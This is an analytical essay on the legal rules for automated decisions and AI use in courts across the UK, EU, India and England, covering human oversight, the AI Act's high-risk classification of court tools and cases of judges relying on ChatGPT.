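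The consequences of failing the test are milder, however. Outside decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, an organisation may let software decide as long as it tells people, hears their objections, provides human intervention on request and lets them contest the result. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, describes this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" in its March 2026 draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, quoted by Inside Privacy. The law firm Wiggin reports that the draft also proposes a broad definition of "decision". That definition might cover scores like SCHUFA's, though the CJEU's judgment came after Brexit and doesn't bind UK courts.

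For law enforcement, Parliament added a parallel set of rules to the *Data Protection Act 2018*, fully in force since 5 February 2026. They cover only decisions with adverse effects. If a solely automated decision uses sensitive data, the person must have explicitly consented or a law must require or authorise the decision. A risk score built from age and criminal record uses no sensitive data, so data protection law would let a police force act on it automatically if the safeguards were in place. Article 11 of the EU directive, by contrast, would require a law authorising the decision. Other UK law still restricts such automation, because an official generally can't hand over a discretion that Parliament gave to them personally.

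Police can also skip the safeguards where necessary, for instance to avoid prejudicing an investigation or to protect public security. If software puts a suspect under intensive monitoring and telling him would ruin the operation, the force may choose not to tell him, provided it reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. This review happens after the decision has taken effect, and the suspect may never know there was a decision he could contest.

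With Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations declaring that a given kind of review does or doesn't count as meaningful. This power could matter more than anything above, since the regulations could either rule out the eleven-second review or make it lawful.

Organisations already differ over what "meaningful" requires, and the ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) reports evidence of inconsistent implementation. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), which advises London's local authorities, notes that human review helps determine in law whether a decision was solely automated and is also a legal duty in its own right. It calls for review that is timely, competent and more than a token gesture, but a reviewer can meet all three requirements and still miss the tool's mistakes.

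### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who researches government algorithms, thinks rules like these can do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted solely automated decisions, others stressed that officials could depart from the tool, and others required meaningful human input. Courts have used the same reasoning as these policies. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score at sentencing as long as it didn't determine the sentence.

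Green's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The policies allow risky tools on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. People mostly can't do what this requires, which is to notice wrong outputs and correct them without adding errors of their own.
3. The tools therefore stay about as dangerous as they were, but now look safe enough to adopt.
4. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the overseer.

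Green relied largely on experiments for the second premise. In one, which he and Yiling Chen published in 2019, members of the public predicted the behaviour of criminal defendants. Even with a risk score to help them, they were less accurate than the score alone. They were poor at judging the score's accuracy or their own, and they responded to it in racially biased ways. Green also cited research in which explaining a model's output didn't reliably help people catch its mistakes.

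Human oversight can increase the number of errors. In a hypothetical case, a tool gives 10 wrong recommendations and 90 sound ones. A reviewer corrects 4 of the wrong ones but rejects 8 of the sound ones, so the total rises from 10 errors to 14.

Critics of the second premise can object that lay people in an online experiment aren't judges, and the Dane County judge didn't obey the tool. But Green's claim is about whether departures improve decisions, and a judge can depart from a tool without correcting its errors. Errors in bail decisions are also hard to count, because a judge who rejects a recommendation based on an accurate forecast may value liberty more than the tool's designers did.

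Another reply is that oversight can work if the conditions are good enough. Sterz, Baum and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an overseer needs the power to change outcomes, enough understanding of the system and its situation, self-control, and suitable intentions. This seems right, but it only partly answers Green, who objects to policies that assume these conditions without checking. A judge with forty hearings in a morning has the power and probably the intentions, but doesn't have enough time to act on them.

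The third premise, that oversight rules legitimise bad tools, has the least support. Showing this would require cases where an agency would have rejected a tool without the promise of a human reviewer. That mechanism is plausible, and suppliers do advertise human control, but Green didn't measure how often the promise of review changes an agency's decision. Even a reviewer who catches few errors also gives the defendant someone to address, which has some value of its own.

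Green would shift the burden of proof from the reviewer to the agency. Before the public or its representatives approve a tool, the agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. He doesn't conclude that officials should let the tools run alone. Even with this process, voters may approve a harsh or inaccurate tool that will never be used on them.

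### What the AI Act adds

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to Green's demands than data protection law does. It applies to high-risk systems, which include many tools for courts and police. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to:

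- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it

For certain face recognition matches, two people must normally confirm the result separately. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

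The Act meets part of Green's complaint, because it requires more than a bare right to override and no longer places responsibility only on the person using the system. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems, including how they will arrange human oversight.

But Article 14 of the AI Act mostly covers what an overseer is able to do, while Article 22 of the GDPR concerns what the person actually contributed to a decision. Adams could have excellent training and a clearly marked override button and still sign every order without reading it. Her software might then comply with Article 14 even though her orders were still solely automated decisions.

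The Act's checks are also weaker than Green wants. Providers of most court and police tools assess their own compliance, public bodies write their own rights assessments, and neither needs public approval. A regulator could cite the word "effectively" to ask for proof that overseers catch errors, but the Act doesn't require testing with real users or set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The high-risk duties don't start until December 2027, under a delay that the Council gave final approval in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

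## Which court tasks count as assistance

The AI Act's oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems, so a court needs to know which of its tools are high-risk. The most detailed official guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which goes through court software example by example. India's Supreme Court and the judiciary of England and Wales have shorter lists, and the three sources treat some of the same tasks quite differently.

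### How the AI Act sorts court tools

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a stand-alone system high-risk. Its entry for courts, point 8(a), covers systems meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. The Act joins these activities with "and", but the Commission reads them as alternatives, so a system that helps with any one of them is covered. Point 8(a) also covers similar uses in arbitration and other ways of resolving disputes out of court.

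Classifying a court tool takes up to three questions:

1. Who is it for? Judges count, and so may an expert whom the court appoints. Court administrators don't, and neither do the parties' lawyers, so the same research program can be high-risk in the judge's office and not in the claimant's.
2. Does it help with the judging? Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, leaves out ancillary administrative tasks, which don't affect the administration of justice in individual cases.
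3. If it does help, does one of the four exceptions in Article 6(3) apply?

A tool can therefore fall outside point 8(a), be covered by it but exempt, or be high-risk. The European Commission's web page *Administration of justice and democratic processes* sorts the court examples into these three groups.

Whether a court task counts as assistance depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider defines before selling it or putting it into service. This turns the step criterion into law, so the system's classification doesn't depend on how judges later use it.

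### The four exceptions

Article 6(3) exempts a system that falls within Annex III if its purpose is one of the following:

- A narrow procedural task, such as filing documents under fixed headings or detecting duplicates.
- Improving the result of finished human work. The system may make a judgment clearer, for example, but not change its conclusion.
- Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them. A court might use such a system to flag unusually long sentences, but a person must properly review each flag before it influences a completed decision.
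- A preparatory task, which organises material for a later human assessment without making any part of that assessment. Indexing and linking documents are examples.

The provider judges for itself whether its system qualifies for one of the four exceptions. The European Commission wants them read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights, and it links all four to the condition that the system doesn't materially influence the outcome.

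Suppliers will probably rely most on the word "preparatory", since nearly everything done before a judge signs an order is preparation of some kind. SCHUFA used much the same defence when it said it only supplied information to banks. The draft guidelines limit the exception according to how specific the output is. Software can be preparatory if it shows an official the legal provisions relevant to a type of benefit claim, because it doesn't analyse the claim, but not if it evaluates the particular claim or recommends a result.

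A system that profiles people doesn't qualify for any of the four exceptions. A tool that sorts new claims by subject, for example, becomes high-risk if it also estimates how likely each claimant is to miss a deadline. Grouping people by age or sex isn't necessarily profiling, because profiling requires some assessment or prediction about the person. The person profiled could also be the judge. In one of the Commission's examples, software that looks for inconsistent hiring decisions loses its exception because it evaluates the recruiters. Software that assessed judges' characteristics while comparing their sentences would presumably lose it too.

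### The Commission's court examples

Point 8(a) does not cover most court registry work, such as anonymising judgments, checking fee payments, finding delivery addresses, and assigning cases according to judges' specialisation, workload and holidays. It also does not cover transcribing hearings, even though transcripts become part of the case file and the Commission accepts that inaccuracies may affect fundamental rights. The Commission regards transcription as technical recording that involves no analysis or evaluation.

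More surprisingly, the draft also puts a tool that searches a large body of evidence and builds a chronology outside, reasoning that it organises the material without drawing conclusions from it. That reasoning is hard to accept for every chronology. If a neighbour's statement puts an argument at nine in the evening and a text message suggests eleven, the software has to treat the two documents as describing one argument or two, and perhaps choose a time. A tool that showed both entries with links to their sources would fit the draft's example, but one that merged them without telling the user would be interpreting the facts.

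The exempt group includes tools that use the content of a case only for simple tasks. One sorts incoming claims by type, such as contract or inheritance. Another extracts the names of parties and witnesses so that clerks can send summonses. Software that proofreads a judge's draft is also exempt if it doesn't change the content.

A program that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and lists factual questions the draft doesn't address also counts as assistance. It isn't allowed to suggest the answers or assess anyone's credibility. The design is promising because the judge, like Judge Clark, has to reach a view before the software comments on it. The software could still steer the judge by which omissions it lists.

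The high-risk examples are closer to the court's decision. They include software that reads the facts, picks precedents and suggests how they apply, and software that drafts decisions in small claims. Drafting a payment order is high-risk even when nobody disputes the debt, because the draft is so close to the decision. A tool that recommends whether a claim is admissible is also high-risk, even if court staff review the recommendation.

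A small new feature can be enough to move a tool into the high-risk class:

| Tool | Not high-risk while it | Probably high-risk once it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Turns speech into text and finds where a topic came up | Selects the key arguments |
| Claim sorting | Labels a claim "contract" or "inheritance" | Recommends whether to admit it |
| Legal search | Searches by keyword or area of law | Picks precedents by analysing the facts |
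| Case assignment | Balances workload and specialisation | Assesses whether the court has jurisdiction |
| Draft checking | Lists questions the draft doesn't address | Suggests how to answer them |

A judge who reads a three-hour transcript decides which of the defendant's arguments matter. If transcription software highlights five of them, it has made part of that assessment, even though the words in the transcript may be the same. The judge may never notice an argument the software didn't highlight.

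Suppliers can't avoid the high-risk class by splitting a product into harmless parts. One example is a system for repetitive cases that groups claims with similar facts, searches for similar past decisions, and suggests text for the new decision. The grouping would be exempt on its own as a preparatory task, but the Commission assesses the parts together by their combined effect on the decision. The draft is less clear about a transcription tool from one supplier that feeds a summary tool from another. It suggests that a component is exempt only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't contribute to the high-risk purpose. That would be hard to argue if the summary depends on the transcript.

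### A line within assistance

Point 8(a) covers systems that "assist" a judicial authority, so every court tool it classifies as high-risk formally counts as assistance. The Act distinguishes uses by whether the help comes close to the judge's own assessment, not by whether the tool assists or replaces the judge.

Human review doesn't lower a tool's risk class. A provider can't take a drafting system out of the high-risk group by requiring a judge to approve each draft. According to the European Commission, human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose. It can matter to the exceptions, but only as evidence that the system's task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. High-risk systems are already required to have human oversight, so it would make little sense if promising that oversight exempted a system from the requirement.

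Drafting software is therefore in the same class whether a judge signs its drafts unread, as Judge Adams does, or rewrites every paragraph, as a colleague does. Judge Clark's recommendation tool is high-risk even though it has never changed one of her decisions. Judge Brown's search tool is harder to classify. One of the Commission's examples puts evidence-search software outside point 8(a), but the draft also denies the exception for narrow procedural tasks to tools that sort material into more and less useful, and an example about visa files rules out hiding documents. Brown's tool would probably be high-risk, because leaving out most of the file implies a judgment about which facts matter.

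Recital 61 of the Act says that AI can support judges' decision-making power but should not replace it, and that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". A recital explains a law's purpose and can help a court interpret an unclear article, but it can't create a prohibition by itself. Read literally, point 8(a) doesn't cover a system that decides cases without a judge, because that system wouldn't be assisting anyone. A court would probably resist a reading that regulated systems that assist judges but not systems that replace them. Still, anyone challenging the use of AI in place of a judge would do better to rely on the right to a fair trial, data protection law or a national constitution than on the recital.

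General-purpose chatbots are also hard to classify, because their providers didn't design them for courts. A judge can paste in the facts of a dispute and ask for the best precedents, which is what the Commission's high-risk research tool does. Under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. That could apply to a court that tells its judges to use a chatbot this way, but it is much less certain that one judge's improvised question would be enough.

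These classifications could still change. The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and warns that their examples aren't exhaustive. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. It doesn't appear to have adopted one by early December. Even the final guidelines won't be binding. Only the CJEU can interpret the Act with authority, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, though national regulators will probably follow the Commission's reading.

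The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says the EU postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 partly because technical standards were late. By that update, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared. The Commission is also preparing a form for the fundamental rights assessments that public bodies will have to make. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the draft is open for comment until 15 January 2027.

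### India's draft regulations

India's draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts define an adjudicatory function as one that directly involves applying law to facts to determine someone's rights, liabilities, status or obligations. These functions include hearing cases, recording evidence, framing the issues and giving judgment. All other functions are administrative, including scheduling, issuing summonses and checking new filings for defects. The draft, attached to the Supreme Court of India's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026), was open for comment from 3 June to 15 July 2026.

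The list of permitted uses covers both kinds of function, with scheduling and anonymisation listed alongside legal research, retrieving precedents and summarising documents. Each use needs written approval from the responsible court body, and anything not on the list needs a separate approval with reasons.

The distinction matters more for verification. Officers must take reasonable care to verify AI output before using it, but output from an administrative tool that the court's AI secretariat has certified as reliable counts as verified, so nobody has to check it each time. The draft otherwise requires human judgment, but it also lets an officer skip verification by recording reasons, and it doesn't limit this power to administrative work.

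Courts may not use AI to score people's risk for any purpose, to predict how parties or witnesses will behave, or to forecast the outcome of a dispute. They also may not use an unexplainable system where it could materially affect someone's rights or liberty. The EU's high-risk class has no such bans, because it attaches duties to a tool but leaves the court free to use it.

The rules on judgments can give different results in the same case. Regulation 4 requires every AI system to function "solely in an assistive capacity". Regulation 20 forbids a judicial outcome reached through algorithmic decision-making "alone", or solely on the basis of AI output. Adams breaches regulation 4 because her software does all the work rather than assisting her. But a lawyer could argue that the outcome was not reached by algorithm alone, because Adams read the caption, signed the order and had the power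 to refuse.

A further prohibition narrows this loophole. No AI system may adjudicate or sentence without a human in the loop, and its output must be subject to "independent judicial evaluation". If courts took that requirement seriously, Adams's signature would not meet it. But the same clause seems to accept that an AI system can adjudicate as long as somebody evaluates the result, which is hard to reconcile with a purely assistive role.

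The choice between these readings matters because breaches of regulation 20 must go to the secretariat and then to a committee of judges, which can suspend the system. The draft attaches no such procedure to regulation 4. If "alone" keeps its ordinary meaning, regulation 20 has the stronger enforcement but sets the weaker standard. The drafters could avoid this by prohibiting any outcome that a judge hasn't independently evaluated, and by removing the power to skip verification in adjudicatory work.

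### England and Wales

The English rules sort tasks mainly by how reliably AI performs them. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) lists summarising long texts, planning presentations and handling emails as potentially useful. It advises against using AI for legal research to find new material the judge can't verify independently. It also advises against using AI for legal analysis, because public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning".

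An objection based on a tool's mistakes can weaken as the tool improves. The English objection to AI legal research would lose most of its force if the tools never made mistakes, whereas the Commission would still class a precedent-selecting tool as high-risk. The English objection may already be weakening. In June 2026 the Ministry of Justice planned to test AI in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases. Scottish Legal News reported that the AI would analyse case material, do legal research and identify cases ready for trial.

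Under the guidance, judges "must always read the underlying documents", however good the software is, because AI can't replace their direct engagement with the evidence. Taken literally, this rule would stop Brown from relying on his 40 documents. A judge might use a summary to get an overview of a long file or to find a passage again, but would still have to read the file.

A newer document, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued on 9 October 2026, says that AI will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". Scottish Legal News, in *England*, reports that the statement prohibits AI from determining outcomes or displacing judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or the exercise of discretion. "Displacing" is a better word than India's "alone", because software can displace a judge's reasoning even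 when the judge still signs the decision.

According to *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026), the statement also requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. There is no general exemption for tools with a good record, though India has one for administrative tools. Checking could take considerable time, because verifying that a summary of 600 documents omits nothing important means reading all 600. A judge without that time may start approving summaries on trust. Pilots have tried to measure how much human checking different tools need, which seems the right step before imposing the same duty on all of them.

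### The same tasks under three sets of rules

The EU column below shows how the law classifies each tool. Courts may use high-risk tools if the duties that apply to those tools are met. The other columns show what the rule-makers permit, advise or are testing.

| Task | EU draft guidelines | India's draft | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymising judgments | Outside | Permitted | Redaction pilots |
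| Transcribing hearings | Outside | Permitted if an officer certifies accuracy | Pilots |
| Assigning or listing cases | Assignment by workload and specialisation outside | Scheduling and prioritising permitted | Planned trial to identify trial-ready cases |
| Building a chronology | Outside if it draws no conclusions | Not listed | Pilots |
| Summarising case documents | Probably high-risk if it selects key arguments | Permitted | Useful, but the judge must read the documents |
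| Finding precedents | Keyword search outside or exempt; selection from the facts high-risk | Permitted | Advised against for unfamiliar law |
| Editing a judge's draft for style | Exempt | Not listed | No specific rule |
| Recommending whether to admit a claim | High-risk | Not listed, though checks for filing defects are permitted | AI may not determine outcomes |
| Drafting a small-claims decision | High-risk | Not listed; needs independent evaluation by a judge | AI may not displace the judge's reasoning |

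The rule-makers differ most over summaries and legal research. India lists both as permitted uses, alongside scheduling, while under the EU draft their classification depends on what the tool selects and why. The rule-makers agree most about clerical work, but some of that agreement depends on the word "administrative", which covers tasks that affect the people in a case very differently.

### How administrative is administrative work?

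Prioritising cases doesn't involve applying law to facts, so it is administrative under the Indian definition. But if a court hears ten cases a week and software moves a man in custody from twentieth place in the queue to ninetieth, he waits nine weeks for his trial instead of two. The delay could also affect the result, since witnesses forget things and some defendants plead guilty to get out of jail sooner. The Commission's examples cover assigning cases to judges but not choosing which cases come first. A priority tool might fall outside point 8(a) because it interprets neither facts nor law, even though it affects individual cases and so isn't ancillary in the sense of recital 61.

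The planned Crown Court pilot raises a related difficulty. A clerk can tell whether a form is missing, but deciding that a case is ready for trial may require judging whether the evidence is complete. A tool that makes that judgment looks more like the Commission's admissibility example than like a calendar.

Case assignment can matter even more. Magistrates in the Harris County study often disagreed about similar defendants, so the choice of magistrate will have decided many cases. Assigning cases at random or by workload doesn't remove this effect, but it does stop anyone from choosing a magistrate to get a particular outcome. A tool that learned from past data to send cases wherever they finish fastest might send most evictions to the judge who grants them most readily. It would use only workload and speed, so the Commission's example would seem to cover it. German courts fix their allocation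 rules in advance to prevent manipulation, because the constitution guarantees everyone their lawful judge. Learned assignment rules would need at least that much scrutiny, including a check on whether some kinds of litigant keep getting the same judge.

Transcription is the clearest case of clerical work that can change a result, as the dropped word in the earlier bail case shows. The European Commission calls transcription a largely clerical task that doesn't "directly" affect justice in individual cases, but an error in a transcript can still affect it indirectly. Human stenographers make mistakes too, and a recording lets people correct them, but only if somebody has a reason to listen to it again. India's draft would create that reason by requiring an officer to certify the transcript. The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply to a tool that only transcribes, so a European court that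 wants the same check has to put it in its own rules.

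## Judgments drafted with AI

Unlike a transcript, a draft judgment contains the court's decision itself: the facts, the law, the result and the reasons. If a judge agrees with an AI draft, the signed judgment will look the same whether she worked through the case or, like Judge Adams, signed the draft without reading it. This makes drafting the hardest court task to classify as assistance or replacement.

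*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) reports that an advisory committee of the New York courts has told judges they may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment. This is hard to follow literally, because a draft has to reach some result. A judge who asks for a draft without saying who should win has delegated at least a first attempt at judgment. The permission is also limited, because the same court system considers general-purpose AI tools unsuitable for legal writing and research.

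### What judges report

For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a survey to a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. More than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. A question about purposes drew 110 answers:

- legal research: 30.0%
- reviewing documents: 15.5%
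- informing decisions: 4.5%
- editing documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions: 2.7%
- drafting such documents: 1.8%
- making decisions: 1.8%

Each 1.8% figure represents two judges. Even if those who replied are typical, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 6%. They may not be typical, because judges who use AI heavily could be more eager than others to answer, or more reluctant to admit it. Fifteen judges reported using AI in their work, then said a few questions later that they didn't. The two who "make decisions" with AI could have meant anything from setting a hearing date to reaching a verdict.

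In the same survey, 39.8% of judges said that other people in their chambers used AI for legal research, and some didn't know whether anyone did. Only 20.4% formally prohibited staff from using AI, while 24.1% had no official policy. Since clerks often write first drafts in American courts, a judge can receive a draft written with AI without knowing it.

### The argument from law clerks

Law clerks in the United States are usually recent graduates who work for one judge for a year or two. A defender of AI drafting can argue from this practice:

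1. A judge may sign a judgment that a clerk drafted.
2. This is acceptable because the judge reads the draft, agrees with it and takes responsibility for it.
3. A judge can do the same with an AI draft.
4. So a judge may sign a judgment that AI drafted.

Not every legal system accepts that judges may use clerks' drafts. In *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen describe focus groups they held in 2025 with 12 UK judges, five of them Supreme Court justices. Most of the justices said they wrote their own judgments. One lets an assistant prepare a chronology but goes back to the individual documents when writing. A judge who thinks this way could agree that AI drafts are comparable to clerks' drafts and conclude that both are improper. The group was more open to AI drafting in lower courts, where judges have many more cases and less time to write.

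The second premise has some legal support. In *Cojocaru*, a Canadian medical case, the trial judge copied large parts of the plaintiffs' written arguments almost word for word. The Supreme Court of Canada held that copying doesn't automatically invalidate a judgment (Lee, 2026, *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*). A challenger must show that a reasonable person would conclude the judge hadn't considered the issues and decided them independently. If a judge can adopt the words of someone trying to win the case, the origin of the words can't be decisive. Lee, a Canadian lawyer, thinks a judgment written with AI assistance would probably fail the test. That seems too strong, because a judge who used AI but had studied the evidence and reached her own view should pass.

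But the judge's review may be only part of what makes clerks' drafts acceptable. Clerks also have three qualities that an AI tool may lack.

A judge can ask a clerk why a draft rejects a witness's account, which documents the clerk read and what the clerk was unsure about. She can put the same questions to a language model and often get useful answers, but those answers are newly generated text and may not describe how the model produced the draft. This matters less if the judge treats the answers as leads and checks them against the file.

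Clerks also have duties, such as keeping the case confidential and staying out of cases in which they have a personal interest, and they can lose their jobs for breaching them. A court can impose some equivalent duties on a software supplier by contract, including confidentiality, but the threat of dismissal has no effect on the software itself. This is a weaker objection to AI drafting than it looks, because duties mostly guard against carelessness and dishonesty, and even a conscientious clerk can misread a statute.

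Finally, the judge chooses the clerk, and after a few months she knows what to check. She may have learned, for example, that the clerk is excellent on procedure but careless with dates. A court administration usually chooses the software, and an update can change the software's weaknesses overnight. Hundreds of judges may also use the same model, so one misreading of a rule can appear in hundreds of drafts, whereas a clerk's misreading affects only one judge's drafts. But a court can test a shared model on thousands of old cases before anyone relies on it, which it can't do with a clerk.

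The third premise, that a judge can review an AI draft as she would a clerk's, seems the weakest. Williams distinguishes errors of commission, such as an invented quotation, from errors of omission, such as a missing precedent. A judge can catch an invented quotation by looking it up, but she has to redo the research to find a missing precedent. Clerks leave things out too, but a clerk produces a few drafts a month, while software can produce fifty in a morning. If the judge's total reading time stays the same, she will spend less of it on each draft.

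The clerk argument therefore shows that a judgment can belong to a judge who didn't write it. Whether an AI draft becomes her own judgment depends on how she reviews it, and the argument is based on the unsupported assumption that she will review it as well as she would a clerk's draft.

### Deciding before or after the draft

Sir Colin Birss, Chancellor of the High Court in England and Wales, uses AI only after he has written a judgment. At an event covered in Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026), he said he uploads the finished text to the judiciary's secure chatbot to check for inconsistencies. He doesn't always agree with the results but has clarified wording because of them, according to New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026). He noted that clerks and assistants can do the same check, but the software takes seconds.

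Because Birss writes his reasons before using the tool, it can't have suggested the result, and he has already tested those reasons by writing them down. Its suggestions concern particular sentences, which he can compare with what he meant. He could still change his mind if the tool exposed a real contradiction, but that would be assistance, because he would be responding to a flaw in his reasoning.

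One judge in the UK focus groups wanted an AI that reads the paperwork and produces a short summary with a suggested answer. The judge expected this to save 10% of their time. But the judge would then see the suggested answer before reading the evidence, and a judge who expects a claim to fail may read an ambiguous email as evidence against it.

The time saved also gives the judge a reason, unrelated to the merits of the case, to accept the draft. Lee describes the promise of AI as cutting four hours of drafting to forty minutes. Suppose a judge spends those forty minutes on a draft and finds she would decide the other way. If she then writes her own judgment, the case takes four hours and forty minutes, so accepting the draft would save her four hours.

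AI can reduce this pressure more easily than a clerk can, because it can write a second draft with the opposite result in a minute or two. A court could require one draft for each side and show the judge both, so that neither result would be the default. The judge would have more to read, and both drafts might leave out the same document.

A judge can also decide first and then tell the software to write the reasons. This keeps the tool's suggestion from influencing the result, but the judge no longer tests the decision by writing out the reasons. Suppose a judge decides to reject a claim because a letter arrived late, then notices while writing that the contract counts from the day of posting. Software told to reject the claim might write a fluent argument that avoids the problem. One of the UK judges described thinking the result through as a critical part of writing a judgment.

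Even Birss's method may have a weakness, because he gives the chatbot his finished judgment, including his conclusion. Another focus group member valued AI because it isn't told what answer the judge expects, and so might avoid the judge's confirmation bias. For a more independent check, the judge could also give the chatbot the case file without the judgment and ask for the best argument on each side.

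### The Colombian judge who asked ChatGPT

The outcome of a case in Colombia depended on whether the judge consulted AI before or after deciding. A mother had asked a health insurer to waive the fees for her autistic son's therapy and pay for his transport. She won, and the insurer appealed. In January 2023 a circuit judge upheld the ruling. In his judgment he set out his conclusion, the constitutional provisions and an earlier ruling on nearly identical facts, and found that the fees obstructed the boy's access to care. He then said he would use AI to extend the arguments, and reproduced four questions he had put to ChatGPT, with the answers. He had asked whether an autistic minor was exempt from the fees and whether courts should grant such claims.

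Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, partly because of doubts about whether a judge or an AI had decided it. It held that judges may not use AI to interpret facts or evidence, give the reasons for a decision, or make the decision. Doing so would violate due process, including the right to a decision by the proper judge. But the Court found that ChatGPT had not replaced the judge here, because he had analysed and decided the case before consulting it. The Court therefore upheld his ruling, with some changes that gave the boy more help.

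The court still found that the judge had used the tool improperly, for three main reasons:

- Copying out the questions and answers wasn't transparent enough. The court's own enquiries had shown that ChatGPT's answers varied with the context, for example whether the person asking was a judge or a student.
- ChatGPT had attributed the fee exemption to the wrong law. The judge testified that he had checked the answers, but the error remained in his judgment.
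- He had asked how to resolve the case. The court said judges should ask a general-purpose tool only for descriptive information, such as what autism is.

If someone deleted ChatGPT's answers from the judgment, the constitutional provisions, the precedent and the finding about the fees would still support the result. This deletion test is a useful way to check whether a judge has reasons of his own.

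The court's evidence that the judge decided before asking ChatGPT is less convincing. The court relied on his testimony and the sequence of his written judgment, but a judge could ask ChatGPT first, adopt its answer, and then write a judgment that discusses the precedent before the chatbot. A time-stamped note of the provisional decision, saved before the judge opens the tool, would be better evidence.

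If the judge's account is right, the tool did not influence the result and he remained free to depart from its answer. His use of the tool failed the step criterion because he asked it for an outcome. It failed the reasons criterion only for the borrowed passage, which cited a law he evidently hadn't checked.

### Figures from outside the file

A Dutch court used ChatGPT for a much smaller task, but the output mattered more to the court's reasoning. The dispute concerned lost income from solar panels after a neighbour's roof construction. In a judgment of 7 June 2024, the Gelderland court took the panels' lifespan and the electricity price from ChatGPT, according to CMS's *Dutch lower court uses GenAI in a ruling*. The judge estimated that panels from 2009 last 25 to 30 years, partly on that basis, and settled on 27.5, DutchNews.nl (2024) reported. A court spokesperson said that ChatGPT was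 one of several sources and not decisive.

But some experts put the lifespan at up to 40 years. Counting from 2024, panels installed in 2009 would have about 12.5 years left under the judge's estimate and 25 under the longer one. If compensation were proportional to the remaining years, using the longer estimate would double it. If the judge's estimate is deleted, there is no way to calculate such a sum unless the other sources give a lifespan. The judge's main failure was not giving adequate reasons, because a language model's answer doesn't show the parties which panels, tests or studies the range came from.

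A South African judge also used ChatGPT before reaching a conclusion, but on material in the file. In *Absa Bank v Masina*, decided in August 2026, a car buyer argued that his bank had ignored some of his payments. According to *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* (Mawson, 2026), the judge had ChatGPT match the buyer's payment records to the bank's ledger, disclosed this in the judgment, and reported checking that the result was accurate. The buyer lost the car. Anyone who doubts the result can compare each payment with the ledger, so consulting ChatGPT first seems much less dangerous here than for a question such as whether a witness was lying.

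### Drafts that nobody checked

In 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out errors, as the ABA Journal reported in *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. A law school intern working for Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had used ChatGPT for legal research, and the resulting order contained quotations that didn't exist. In Mississippi, a law clerk to Judge Henry Wingate had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft a ruling. That ruling referred to parties and allegations unconnected to the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025).

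Both orders went onto the court docket before review, FedScoop reported. The judges clearly had formal authority, but the reasons in the orders were partly fictional, and each judge's freedom to reject the draft made no difference because the order became public first.

These cases also complicate the clerk argument, which treats the clerk and the software as alternatives, because the judges had both. A judge who trusts a clerk's research may check the draft lightly, without knowing that the clerk relied on a chatbot. Neals had prohibited AI for research and drafting, but only verbally. In a letter quoted in Fox News' *Federal judges acknowledge court ruling errors*, he said he had since put the policy in writing. A written policy is clearer, but it won't help a judge detect a clerk who breaks it.

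In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec judgment for more than $120 million in a commercial fraud case contained references to invented cases. National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?* reports that the defendants are appealing and allege that the judgment cites Supreme Court of Canada decisions that don't exist. Nobody has confirmed that the judge used AI, though Lee writes as if it were established, so we can't tell what a tool did, if one was used, or how much it influenced the result. If the decisions don't exist, the judgment fails the reasons criterion regardless of who or what invented them, and an appeal court can establish that without knowing anything about the software.

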